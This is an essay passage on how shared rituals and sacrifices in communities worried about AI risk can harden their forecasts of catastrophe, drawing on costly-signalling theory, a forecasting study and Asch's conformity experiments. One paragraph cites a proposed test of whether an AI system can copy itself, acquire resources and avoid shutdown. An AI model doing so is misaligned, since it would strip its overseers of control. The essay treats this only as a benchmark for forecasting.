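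The friendships and sacrifices that hold a group together can make its beliefs harder to give up. Sacrifice also persuades others. In *Evolution of Costly Displays*, Henrich links demanding acts such as fire-walking to deep commitment to a group's beliefs. He argues that we learn from people who back their words with actions, because liars would rarely make such sacrifices. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Someone whose colleagues have given up careers for a belief may become more certain of it than the evidence justifies.

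People who don't share rituals are also slow to change their minds. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their disagreement for eight weeks. Neither group held rituals together. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. So a group that gave up its ceremonies to become more open-minded might lose companionship and gain very little.

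Building the group around something other than the forecast would make more sense. The Montana believers could ignore their leaders' dates and still belong, because they shared a faith and a weekly routine. Organizers would have to rewrite a Solstice about imminent extinction after good news about AI, but not one about winter and friendship. Arnold's reluctance to repeat the 2025 theme and his search for a speaker who didn't work on AI risk fit this approach.

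Allowing visible disagreement should also help. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants often went along with the actors, but they did so only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. At a ritual, one respected speaker who puts the chance of doom at 2% could make it easier for people who privately agree to say so. Organisers could also take an anonymous poll beforehand and announce the results from the stage, so that nobody has to guess what the others believe, as Heninger did in 2023.

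Forecasts need to include events that people would live to see, because nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of extinction. The worried group and the sceptics made some progress on this when they found that they would both learn a lot from whether independent testers could show, by 2030, that an AI system was able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A community could write down such tests in advance, along with how much each result should change its members' beliefs, and ask outsiders to judge the results.

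Nobody has tested whether these practices work in groups that fear AI, and some would weaken the ritual. People singing together about catastrophe don't want to hear a dissenting estimate. That is a reason to keep the ritual separate from the debate, with the poll in the lobby and the argument on another day. It also helps if different people lead them, because an audience finds it harder to doubt a forecaster who has just led them through an emotional ceremony.
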